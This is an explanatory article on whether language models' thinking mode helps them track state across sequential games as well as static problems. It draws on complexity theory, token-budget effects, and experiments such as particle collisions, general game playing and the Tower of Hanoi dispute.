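# Does extended reasoning help language models keep track of state in sequential games, or only in static problems?

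## What it means to track state, and what thinking mode changes

State tracking is working out the current condition of a system from a known starting point and the changes made since. A chess player does it when following a game from a list of moves, without a board. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face the same task in any game or job with many steps. They produce text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Many have a thinking mode, in which the model writes a long reasoning trace before its answer. In non-thinking mode, it answers without a trace. *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation page for the Claude models, credits the mode with better results on complex mathematics, coding and analysis. Many mathematics problems are static, meaning that one prompt holds all the information and the model answers once. Whether a trace also helps after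 dozens of moves in a game depends a good deal on how the tester sets up the game.

Three cups stand at positions A, B and C, with a coin under the cup at A. Someone swaps the cups at A and B, then those at B and C, then those at A and C. The coin moves with its cup to B, then to C, then back to A. The state is everything about the present situation that determines which moves are possible and what they do. In this example, each swap is a move and the state is just the coin's position. Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, write the task as Sₜ = Uₜ(Sₜ₋₁), meaning that the state at step t is the result of applying update t to the previous state. The order of the updates matters. If the B-C swap came first, followed by A-B and A-C, the coin would end at B instead of A.

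*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) divides state tracking into modeling the situation, understanding what each update does, and remembering the current state. Its tests, in which three people swap places or objects up to ten times, help to separate these abilities. Almost all the models answered near-perfectly when there were no updates, so they could follow the description. The accuracy of older models such as GPT-3.5 dropped sharply by the second update.

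In the cup sequence, the coin ends where it began, so a program that ignored every swap would still give the right answer. Rezaee and colleagues guard against this with a "stateless" baseline that answers from the starting position alone. On a question with two options, it scored between 39% and 61% once there was at least one update, about the same as guessing.

Swaps are demanding updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks four kinds of update by difficulty: setting a value once, overwriting it with a new value, changing it based on its current value (such as adding 3), and exchanging two values. Recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the first two, but their accuracy on the other two fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Three cups are too few for the theoretical worst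 case, which begins with five objects, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains.

### Three ways to present the same game

In the first version, the tester says where the coin is after each swap (B, then C, then A), so the model only has to read the last line.

In the second version, the model receives the starting position and the swaps and has to work out the rest. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) use this moves-only form for chess in *Tracking World States with Language Models*. They reason that a model must have some estimate of the position to produce valid continuations from moves alone.

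In the third version, the model secretly chooses where to hide the coin and is then told the swaps. The conversation gives neither the coin's current position nor its starting point, so the model has to stay consistent with its own private choice. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) defines a class of such tasks, with the secret word in Hangman as the standard case, and proves that a model whose only input is the public conversation cannot do them reliably. Suppose the tester asks, after the three swaps, whether the coin is at A. The correct answer is yes if the coin started at A and no if it started at B or C, but the conversation is identical in all three cases. A model that sees only the conversation will therefore give the same answer, or the same mixture of answers, each time. If the trace in which it chose the hiding place is still in its input, though,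 the game becomes the moves-only version with a starting point that only the model can read.

In an intermediate case, the model restates the state itself. *Statler* (2023) tested an early GPT-3 model on a three-cups-and-a-ball game with three prompts: give only the final state, list all the states after reading every swap, or write the new state immediately after each swap. The third prompt worked best, and its advantage grew with the number of swaps.

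### Tracking, recall and planning

Tracking is easy to confuse with recall. "Which cups moved in the second swap?" is a recall question because the answer, B and C, is in the text and no later swap changes it. The answer can be hard to find in a long conversation, but the model has no updates to apply. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) separates the two abilities with a shell game of five cups and zero to sixteen swaps. Success with zero swaps shows only that a system has retained the starting position, so evidence of tracking has to come from rounds with swaps. Many real tasks need both abilities. Rawat and colleagues build tests in which the model must work out where a pointer has ended up and then look up the entry at that address in a long list, so it has to get both steps right.

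Planning means choosing moves to reach a goal. The cup game as described requires no planning, because the tester makes every move. If the model had to bring the coin to C in as few swaps as possible, it would need to track the current state and search through possible swaps. Most real games require both tracking and planning, so the final score is a poor measure of tracking. A chess program may follow the position perfectly and still lose, and a legal move may be a lucky guess. Harang and colleagues therefore also ask for the board itself. They grade it by the moves it permits, because a board with one king missing could match the true one on more than 98% of squares and still be useless as a chess position.

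If the tester shows the state every turn, the model has nothing to reconstruct, so a higher score with thinking mode cannot come from reconstructing the state. It probably comes from better planning or more careful reading. To isolate tracking, a tester has to measure the gain from thinking mode once with the state shown and once with only the moves shown, then compare the two gains.

### What "static or sequential" mixes together

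Static problems and sequential games differ in at least three ways, which people often treat as one. The moves may arrive in one prompt or over many turns, the tester may show the state or only the moves, and the reasoning traces from earlier turns may or may not remain in the model's input. For the cup game, these differences combine as follows.

| Turns | What the tester supplies | Earlier traces | The model's job at the third swap |
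|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | State after each swap | None exist | Read the last line |
| One prompt | Swaps only | None exist | Apply three swaps |
| Many turns | State after each swap | Kept or discarded | Read the last line |
| Many turns | Swaps only | Kept | Apply one swap to the last recorded place |
| Many turns | Swaps only | Discarded | Apply all three swaps again from the start |

The difference between the bottom two rows grows as a game goes on. Over 100 turns, a model that can build on its earlier traces applies 100 swaps in total, while one that starts afresh each turn applies 1 + 2 + … + 100, or 5,050. The table assumes that the model's visible replies do not reveal where the coin is. If the tester asks where it is after each swap, the replies become a record of the state, including any mistakes. A chess move such as "knight to f3" records much less of the state.

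### One turn of play

On the second turn of the moves-only game, the model's input consists of the rules, the starting position, the first swap, its own visible reply to that swap, and the new swap, B-C. In thinking mode, the model first writes a trace, which might note that the coin was at B and must now be at C. It then writes the visible reply, which is the only output the other player receives. The next turn begins with a longer input.

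A trace can help because of how language models generate text. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes generation as the repeated application of one function, Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text so far, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Each pass through the model does a limited amount of computation, and only the text carries anything new to the next pass. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. That person could follow a long series of swaps by writing down the coin's place after each one. Levy and colleagues also warn that the words may not function in the model's computation as a reader would understand them, so a sensible-looking trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

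Whether the trace is kept after the turn ends depends on the model. Baldelli and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that standard chat interfaces discard it. That was a fair description of the models they tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but defaults have since changed. According to OpenAI, its models released before GPT-5.6 leave out reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 family includes it. Anthropic keeps earlier traces by default for Opus models from 4.5 onwards and Sonnet models from 4.6, and strips them for older ones.

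Whether a model keeps its reasoning between moves also depends on what counts as a turn. Anthropic's interface treats a series of tool calls and their results as one turn and keeps reasoning traces within it. A tester who delivers each opponent's move as a tool result may therefore preserve reasoning that the same model would lose if the moves came as ordinary messages. Experiments that directly vary how moves are delivered can show how much this affects play.

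### Where the two variants come from

To find out what the trace contributes, a tester compares a model that writes one with a model that does not, keeping the two as similar as possible otherwise. Two variants are a matched pair if they share the same weights (the numbers set during training) or at least started from the same base model. A thinking model from one company and a non-thinking model from another are not a matched pair, because any gap between them could come from differences in size, data or training.

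The closest comparisons between answering with and without extended reasoning come from switching thinking on or off in the same model. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen3's developers first trained it to reason at length, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning traces. The examples without traces contain an empty thinking block instead. Switching thinking off inserts the same empty block, and the model goes straight to its answer. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from the larger ones.

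Testers can also make a model skip its thinking when it has no switch for turning thinking off. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) fills the thinking block with a single sentence stating that the thinking is finished. The weights are again the same in both conditions. But the model may never have been trained to answer from that point, so a low score could partly reflect an unfamiliar format, although the paper found the method surprisingly effective.

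Thinking and non-thinking models that were trained separately are a looser match. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Olmo 3 Instruct starts from the weights that Olmo 3 Think had after its first stage of fine-tuning. It then trains on about 2.2 million further examples with the reasoning traces removed, and later on preference data that includes multi-turn conversations. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a similar order for a model with a different architecture. This extra training could help the non-thinking model in a game of many turns, for reasons unrelated to the trace.

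Many commercial models offer effort levels instead of an on/off switch. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", but GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none", and Anthropic does not allow thinking to be turned off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, so testers can only compare less thinking with more on these models. The labels also mean different things at different companies. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, switched five models between their instant and light thinking settings and found that the average trace ranged from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Gemini 3 Flash had no true off setting, so its "instant" setting was minimal thinking.

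Even when thinking is fully disabled, a model can still reason in its visible answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found explicit steps of inference in 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers to open-ended questions with thinking disabled. Across five models, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of answers without reasoning on such questions from near zero to roughly 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. In the cup game, a non-thinking model may therefore track the coin by writing "B, then C, then A" in its answer. Unless the tester restricts the reply to the move alone, a comparison of thinking and non-thinking modes is between two amounts of written reasoning.

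### Token budgets

Testers usually limit how much a model may write in a turn, and a reasoning trace counts toward that limit. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) shows how much this can distort a comparison between thinking and non-thinking modes, using Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a limit of 256 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, the model solved 87.5% of the problems without thinking and 18.0% with it. The limit cut off 98.6% of the thinking responses, and the few that finished were all correct. Thinking matched non-thinking only when the limit reached 2,048 tokens.

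The effect of a cap also depends on what happens when the model reaches it. A plain limit can end the response before any answer appears, which is why OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens. When Qwen3 reaches its thinking budget, the software inserts a sentence telling the model to answer from the reasoning it has. Some small models need a limit. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the 4-billion-parameter thinking variants of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 sometimes never finished reasoning, and it cut off every thinking model at 32,000 tokens.

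Equal token caps penalise the variant that writes more, but raising its cap gives it more room to work. Rawat and colleagues allowed their thinking models 4,000 tokens and the others 256, and on the harder problems the thinking models often ran out of tokens before answering. In a game, the effect of a cap can build up over turns. *Sanzaru* (2026) ran Qwen-3.8-Flash through 216 episodes of a team game about a bomb whose state changes during play. Success was 20.4% with thinking off, 30.6% with traces capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap, so thinking added about 10 points with the cap and 39 without it.

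## What theory says about written reasoning and state

Most large language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each new token. At each layer, the model computes a set of numbers for every position in the text, using only what the layer below computed for that position and earlier ones. Information can therefore go through at most one processing step per layer. A longer input gives the model more to compute in parallel but no more steps in sequence, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*. A model with 40 layers has 40 sequential steps whether it is tracking ten swaps of cups or ten thousand.

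The software stores those internal numbers from one token to the next, but a later position can use a stored result only at a higher layer than the one that produced it. If the model kept a running tally there, each swap would move the tally to a higher layer until no layers remained. Recurrent neural networks, an older design, don't have this limit because they feed their state back in at every step. A transformer can return a result to the bottom layer only by writing it as a token, which it reads on the next pass.

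### Why five objects are the hard case

Some kinds of tracking need very little depth. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of a light switch. Whether the light is on after a long series of flips depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. Their order doesn't matter, so a circuit can count them all at once.

Three cups allow a shortcut even though the order of swaps matters. Any rearrangement of three cups is a rotation, in which every cup shifts round by the same number of places, or a rotation combined with one swap. A circuit can first compute whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even at every point in the list. It can then use those results to determine which rotations count as clockwise and which as anticlockwise, and add them up. This takes two rounds of counting, however long the list is. Four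 objects need more rounds, but still a fixed number.

This breakdown into rounds of counting does not exist for five objects. Mathematicians call a group of rearrangements "solvable" if it has such a breakdown. The smallest group without one, A5, consists of 60 rearrangements of five objects. A typical problem is to work out where ball 5 ends up after a list of swaps such as "swap balls 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2".

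The swaps can still be processed faster than one at a time. Two consecutive swaps can be merged into a single rearrangement, wherever the balls started. Merging in pairs turns 64 swaps into 32 rearrangements, then 16, and so on down to one after six rounds. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, but the number of rounds still grows without limit as the list gets longer.

Complexity theorists describe this difference with two classes of problems. TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a reasonable number of gates, each of which can count any number of inputs. In NC1, each gate has only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as in the merging method. Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five objects is NC1-complete, so a constant-depth method for it would give one for every problem in NC1.

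Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that a single pass through a transformer stays within TC0. Together, the two results imply that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can track five objects through lists of every length in one pass, however much it is trained. The 2024 paper extends the limit to S4 and Mamba, two designs that process text more like recurrent networks and had seemed better suited to tracking. In its experiments, a recurrent network learned the task with a single layer, while transformers, S4 and Mamba did not learn it with a fixed number of layers. A small modification that lets each input change how the state updates was enough to fix the problem.

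### The unproved assumption

The conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1 is widely held and appears to be still open in early December 2026, although AI systems settled many old problems in complexity theory that year. None of the titles in the theoretical computer science part of the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-produced results up to 7 October, concerns the two classes. In late November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog, the theorist Lance Fortnow called it the field's most important result of the year so far, but wrote that it gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

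If the two classes turned out to be equal, the argument that a model can't track state in one pass would fail, but existing models would be no better at it.

One version of the limit holds without the conjecture. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) considers transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits, however long the input. One pass through such a model stays within AC0, a class whose constant-depth circuits have no counting gates. AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, and therefore smaller than NC1, so these models cannot track five objects in one pass.

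Although real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, Merrill and colleagues prefer to let precision grow slowly with the input, because a transformer with fixed precision cannot spread its attention evenly over a long text. Fixed and growing precision are both idealisations that describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and neither gives the length at which a particular model will fail.

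### Chess as a tracking problem

Merrill and colleagues also prove that following a chess game can be as hard as tracking five objects. In their version of the task, the input is a board and a list of moves, each giving only a piece's starting and ending squares. The output is the final board, or a null result if any move was illegal.

The proof places a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8. It translates each rearrangement of five objects into a fixed series of moves that rearranges these pieces in the same way. Anyone who could always work out the final board would know whether the rook was back on a8, and so would have solved the five-object problem.

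The chess move "g1f3" gives only the source and target squares, so the reader has to know the position to tell which piece moved. In standard notation the move is "Nf3" if the piece is a knight, and Merrill and colleagues note that this may make tracking easier. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of ten million games, uses the harder source-and-target form and never gives the model the board.

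This result is limited evidence about ordinary chess because the proof covers only the worst case. It relies on long games in which four queens and a rook keep changing places, and people don't play such games. He and colleagues point out that a model could fail on some inputs of a worst-case-hard task and still answer nearly all of them correctly. They call a task maximally serial if a single pass can do no better than guessing on typical inputs. Combining random sequences of the 60 rearrangements in A5 is maximally serial if TC0 and NC1 differ, and a guess on that task is right one time in 60. The chess proof does not show that tracking ordinary games is maximally serial. Sixty moves are also few enough to merge in six rounds, so a model with dozens of layers might have enough depth to follow a whole game without writing anything.

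### What written steps add

Suppose the model writes the positions of all five balls after each swap. To write the next line, it has to find the previous one and exchange two entries, which takes the same small amount of work at swap 1,000 as at swap 1. The number of sequential steps grows with the text, so the limit on a single pass no longer restricts the whole calculation.

Li and colleagues prove more generally that a transformer of constant depth can, with T written steps, solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, such proofs typically have the transformer imitate a simple computer and record the machine's state and memory in the generated tokens after each operation.

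Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), found that a transformer gains little power if its written steps grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but gains much more on sequential problems if they grow in proportion to the length itself. This suggests that tracking a game's state takes about one written step per move.

He and colleagues tested these predictions by training small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote the running result after every element solved lists of every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased that text before the answer. Models trained to answer directly succeeded only on short lists, and adding layers let them handle somewhat longer ones. When the researchers varied how many steps a model wrote, only models that wrote one step per element solved the task. This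 gives a reason to expect that a fixed token cap will hurt performance in long games, even when the model reaches an answer before the cap.

Extra tokens alone are not enough. He et al. prove that if the written steps are replaced with filler, or with a repetition of the question, a model can do no better than the best constant-depth circuit. When they erased the finished traces of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This test is harsher than switching to non-thinking mode, where a model can still reason in its visible answer, but it shows that these models depended heavily on their traces for static problems too.

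"State over Tokens", by Levy and colleagues, treats a model's written reasoning, or trace, as the state of its computation, stored outside the model. On this view, the trace holds what the model needs to produce the next token but may leave out much of the work behind it, so a trace in a chess game could help the model track the position correctly without ever listing the board. Replacing old traces with a summary to save space is therefore risky, because a summary that looks complete to a human reader might omit something the model was using.

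### How small errors add up

Being able to track a state in principle does not make a model reliable at every step. Let p be the probability that it makes one update correctly. If p is the same at every step, and an error at one step does not affect the chance of an error at another, the probability of H updates without a mistake is p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the horizon length:

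H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, a model that is right on 99% of steps has a horizon of ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the horizon is 693 steps. The second model would lead by only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single updates, yet it could go ten times as far before half its runs contained an error. If thinking mode produced a gain like this, it might look negligible on a static test but large in a long game.

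Both assumptions are doubtful for real models. Updates may get harder as a game goes on, and one mistake may make the next more likely, so measured horizon lengths can differ considerably from the formula's predictions. The formula also treats every error as final, although a model that checks its work may notice and correct a mistake.

### Carrying the state forward or rebuilding it

The formula leaves out how many updates a model makes, and as the cup game showed, that number is far larger if the model loses its earlier traces. To illustrate the cost in tokens, take a game of 60 turns with one new move per turn, and suppose that applying a move in writing takes 20 tokens. A model that can read the state it wrote last turn needs 20 × 60 = 1,200 tokens for the whole game. A model that starts again from the first move every turn needs

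20 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) = 20 × 1,830 = 36,600 tokens,

or about 30 times as many. With a limit of 1,000 tokens per turn, the second model would run out of room on turn 51.

Real token counts will differ from these. A full chess position takes more than 20 tokens to write out, and a model that keeps its traces has a longer input to read. A model that rebuilds the state may save tokens by working out several moves in a single pass. Still, the number of tokens a model writes grows with the square of the game's length if it rebuilds the state in writing at every move, but only in proportion to the length if it carries the state forward.

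Rebuilding also changes the pattern of errors. Suppose each update is correct 99.9% of the time, under the same two assumptions and with no corrections. On turn 60, both models have a 94% chance of having the right state, because either way it depends on 60 updates. The model that carries the state forward also has a 94% chance of being right on all 60 turns, but the model that rebuilds has only a 16% chance, because it has made 1,830 updates by then.

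One advantage of rebuilding the state is that a mistake on one turn need not carry over to the next. On average, each model has the wrong state on about 1.8 of the 60 turns. Carrying the state forward concentrates those turns in a few games, while rebuilding scatters them across most games. If a single illegal move loses the game, the scattered errors will lose more games.

### Possible weights and trained models

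The limits on a single pass hold for all possible weights, so they apply to every trained transformer of the kind in the proofs. The results about written steps are weaker, because they show only that some weights would solve the problem, and training may never find them. Even if a model can write out a chess position after every move, it might not do so, or might make mistakes when it does. The small transformers that He and colleagues studied did learn to write and use the running result, but they were trained on exactly that task. A commercial model has to apply what it learned on other tasks to an unfamiliar game.

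The theory also gives no reason to expect traces to help only with static problems. The proofs support writing steps down most strongly for a list of five-ball swaps in one prompt, which is a static problem. The same argument applies to a game played over many turns, as long as the model either keeps its earlier work or has enough room to redo it.

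## Tests that give the whole sequence of moves at once

A tester can put a starting state and every move into one prompt and ask for the result. This test is a static problem, but it can require as much state tracking as a long game.

### Particles that exchange velocities

Rawat and colleagues made one of the closest comparisons of this kind. They used two open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 3 and OLMo Hybrid, which share their training data and most of their training recipe. OLMo 3 is an ordinary transformer. In OLMo Hybrid, three of every four layers are recurrent, so they carry a compact running state forward through the text. Each model has a non-thinking variant, Instruct, and a thinking variant, Think.

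One of the five tasks describes particles of equal mass moving along a line, which swap velocities when they collide. In the example prompt, particle A starts with velocity 142, B with 57 and C with 831. A collides with B, which leaves A with 57 and B with 142. B then collides with C, which leaves B with 831 and C with 142. The model has to choose A's final velocity from 142, 57, 831 and 204. The right answer is 57, and a model that ignored the collisions would choose 142.

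The harder versions have up to 64 particles and 64 collisions, with 1,000 problems at each level. The Instruct variants scored between 27% and 40%, where guessing gives 25%. Both Think variants were close to perfect on the easy problems. With 32 particles and 32 collisions, the transformer scored 49% and the hybrid scored 94%. With 64 of each, the hybrid scored 75%, and the transformer ran out of tokens more often before answering.

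Thinking gives the same large gain on easy problems in the other tasks, but the winner on hard problems differs. In the table, the first number in a pair such as (32, 32) is the amount of material to search or hold, and the second is the number of updates or the length of the sequence.

| Task | Instruct variants | Transformer, Think | Hybrid, Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap pointers, then read a bit from a list | 43–53% (transformer), 32–43% (hybrid) | Near-perfect at (4, 4), near chance at (64, 64) | About the same |
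| Swap variables, then find a planet in a table | Near chance | 95–97% at (4, 4), often no answer by (32, 32) | Same start, runs out of tokens sooner |
| Name the missing closing bracket | Near 33%, the chance level | Best 67%, falling to 22% | Best 79%, never below 38% |
| Follow a chain of collisions | 27–40% | 49% at (32, 32) | 94% at (32, 32) |
| Add and subtract in layers | Near 25% at (32, 32), the chance level | 56% at (32, 32) | 30% at (32, 32) |

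The Instruct scores on the first task look better than they are. The example question offers 0, 1, 2 and 3 as answers, but a bit can only be 0 or 1, so a model that noticed this could score 50% by guessing.

Rawat and colleagues suggest that the hybrid is better at long chains of dependent updates and the transformer is better at looking things up. The collision and arithmetic results fit that explanation. But the planet task also consists of swaps whose order matters, followed by a look-up, and the hybrid ran out of tokens first on that task. The hybrid Think model was released as "Think-SFT", so it may have had only the supervised stage of training, although the paper lists the same stages for all four models. The gain from thinking is better supported than any ranking of the two designs.

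The prompts required every model to return only a single line with its answer. The Instruct variants, with a limit of 256 tokens, therefore had to answer almost immediately. Their near-chance scores are what the theory predicts for a model that can't write down intermediate results, but they are weak evidence of how the same models would do if they could reason in their visible answers.

The collision task shows how the Think variants could use up their 4,000 tokens on the harder problems. Models are prompted to keep an up-to-date record of every particle's velocity. If one entry takes five tokens, rewriting all 32 entries after each of 32 collisions would take 32 × 32 × 5 = 5,120 tokens, which is over the limit. A model could use fewer tokens by writing only the two velocities that changed, and the hybrid's 94% suggests it did something like this.

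More tokens might not have helped the failed runs, because most of them appeared to enter what Rawat and colleagues call "doom loops", repeating themselves without getting closer to an answer. The researchers did not test other token limits, so they could not tell how many runs would eventually have finished. Unfinished answers also did not account for all the errors. On the hardest arithmetic problems, the hybrid gave a readable answer more often than the transformer but was right less often.

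### The same model, asked to reason or not

The OLMo variants differ in training as well as in whether they write a trace. Rezaee and colleagues avoided the difference in training by giving each model two prompts, one of which asked it to write out its reasoning before answering. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, before thinking modes were common, so the results are mainly useful for showing which kinds of update benefit from written reasoning.

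In the task where three people swap objects, Llama 3 70B (a 2024 model from Meta) was right every time after one swap, with or without reasoning. After two swaps, it scored 58% without reasoning and 72% with it. After ten, it scored 62% with reasoning and 24% without, which is no better than guessing among three options. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so a difference of a few points means little, but the 38-point gap after ten swaps is far too large to be chance.

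Another task has three rooms with lights and five switches, each of which turns particular lights on or off. After ten presses, Llama 3 70B scored 68% without reasoning and 98% with it. It makes sense that the score without reasoning is higher than on the previous task, because a press sets a light to a fixed value regardless of its earlier state. To answer a question about room C, the model only needs to find the last press that affects room C.

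A variant of the third task supports the same conclusion. Three people stand on a line, and the updates either swap two of them or, in a second version, move one by a stated number of steps. The models did better on the second version, although Rezaee and colleagues had expected the arithmetic to make it harder. Their written answers showed that they did better because they added up each person's moves separately, for example 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, instead of going through the updates in order. This works for moves because addition gives the same total in any order, but it does not work for swaps.

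Asking for reasoning helped only models that could use it. On the object swaps, GPT-3.5 scored 38% after ten updates without reasoning and 36% with it. GPT-4o scored 100% either way, but it was probably writing out the steps in both conditions, because its answers grew longer with the number of updates even when it wasn't asked to reason (the correlation was 0.85, against 0.91 when asked). Its score is therefore not evidence that it tracked the objects silently.

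### Whole games from their rules

Swapping tasks have very simple rules, but Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested language models on 35 games, including chess, checkers, Othello and Pac-Man. They took the rules from public collections of games written in Game Description Language, a logical notation that lets a program play games it has never seen. A state is a list of facts, such as which piece stands on which square. The rules determine which facts hold after each move, and any fact that no rule produces disappears.

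In the multi-step task, the model received the rules and up to ten moves and had to write the complete final state. In a simpler task, it received the current state and one move. A simulator checked the answers, and the table gives the share of final states in which every fact was correct.

| Model | State given, 1 move | From the start, 1 move | 3 moves | 5 moves | 10 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
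| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 86% | 80% | 73% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 68% | 63% | 59% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81% | 35% | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 13% | 9% | 13% | 1% |

The first two columns of results both involve a single move, but every model scored lower when it had to work out the opening position from the rules. Nearly all of GPT-OSS's drop occurs between these two columns, and its score is the same after ten moves as after one. Its low score on the ten-move test is therefore weak evidence that it loses track as a game goes on.

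Two small versions of checkers show how this can happen. Their opening states list both black and white squares, but the rules carry only the black squares forward, so a correct simulator drops the white ones after the first move. The models tended to keep them, an error that doesn't affect where the pieces stand. On these two games, Gemini 2.5 Pro was always right when it was given the current state and always wrong when it had to apply one move to the opening state.

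The accuracy of the two Gemini models does decline steadily as the number of moves grows. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 86% to 70% over nine further moves, which is about 97.7% accuracy per move if the 35 games are treated as one. At that rate, half of its remaining correct runs would contain an error after about 30 more moves. Individual games vary widely around that average. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact position in 60% of trials after one move and 25% after ten. Even after ten moves, its list of facts overlapped with the correct one by 97.5% on average, so the wrong boards were mostly wrong in small details.

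Świechowski and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on familiar words. They repeated the five-move test after replacing names such as "cell" and "capture". Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 73% with the original names to 64% with random strings, 58% with numbered labels such as "term12", and 52% with unrelated dictionary words. The drop with random strings was not statistically significant. Dictionary words may be worse than random strings because their associations conflict with the rules, and numbered labels may be worse because they are easy to confuse with one another.

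GPT-OSS's score fell from 39% to 8% when random strings replaced the recognisable names, and to 1% with dictionary words, so much of its success seems to have depended on those names. Numbered labels lowered even Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, by about 9 points after one move and 18 after ten. A test on a familiar game can therefore overstate how well a model would track an unfamiliar one.

This study's prompts required an answer in a fixed format with no explanation, so Llama 3.3, which has no thinking mode, could not write out the moves before answering. The Gemini models and GPT-OSS can reason before the visible answer. The gap between them and Llama is consistent with a benefit from reasoning, but the models differ in other ways, and the study did not compare any model with thinking on and off.

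### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In a better-known set of tests, the model has to produce the moves itself, all in one answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

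The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, where two rows of checkers change places; River Crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together; and Blocks World, where blocks must be restacked in a given order. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with its non-thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens and took 25 samples for each model and puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and any solution with an illegal move counted as wrong.

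On small puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking ones or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the thinking models did better, and their lead widened as the puzzles grew. On large ones, both kinds scored zero, though the thinking models reached zero at a larger size. In the Tower of Hanoi, each added disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution, so even a one-disk improvement can mean about twice as many correct moves.

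The models wrote longer traces as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they unexpectedly began to write shorter ones, although most models were far below their token limits. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on how far reasoning effort grows with difficulty. Because the models did not write longer traces on the largest puzzles, the results don't show whether longer traces would have helped. Changes in trace length may cause the failures or only accompany them.

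The researchers also put a solution method in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. This barely moved the point of collapse in the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. They concluded that the models have trouble executing steps as well as finding them.

The evidence for this is stronger for the Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping. The method supplied for the Tower of Hanoi gives a definite next move, but it is recursive, so the model must remember which parts of the procedure are unfinished as well as where the disks are. The method supplied for Checker Jumping tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to search, so its failure could come from either planning or execution.

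The Tower of Hanoi is also a mild test of state tracking in the strict sense. Each move in the required format names the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. To find disk 3, a model only has to look up that disk's latest move in its own list. This is more like the room lights than the colliding particles. The puzzle is hard because the model must do this hundreds of times without error while also choosing the right next move.

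### Four objections, tested

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mainly from the experiment's design. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The later version of the Apple paper answers several of the objections in an appendix.

Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so the solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. The instructions also ask for a complete list of moves whenever the model considers a solution in its trace, and again in the final answer. Two lists for 12 disks would also take about 82,000 tokens. The objection about output limits is therefore right for the largest puzzles, and the later version of the paper drops those with more than 12 disks.

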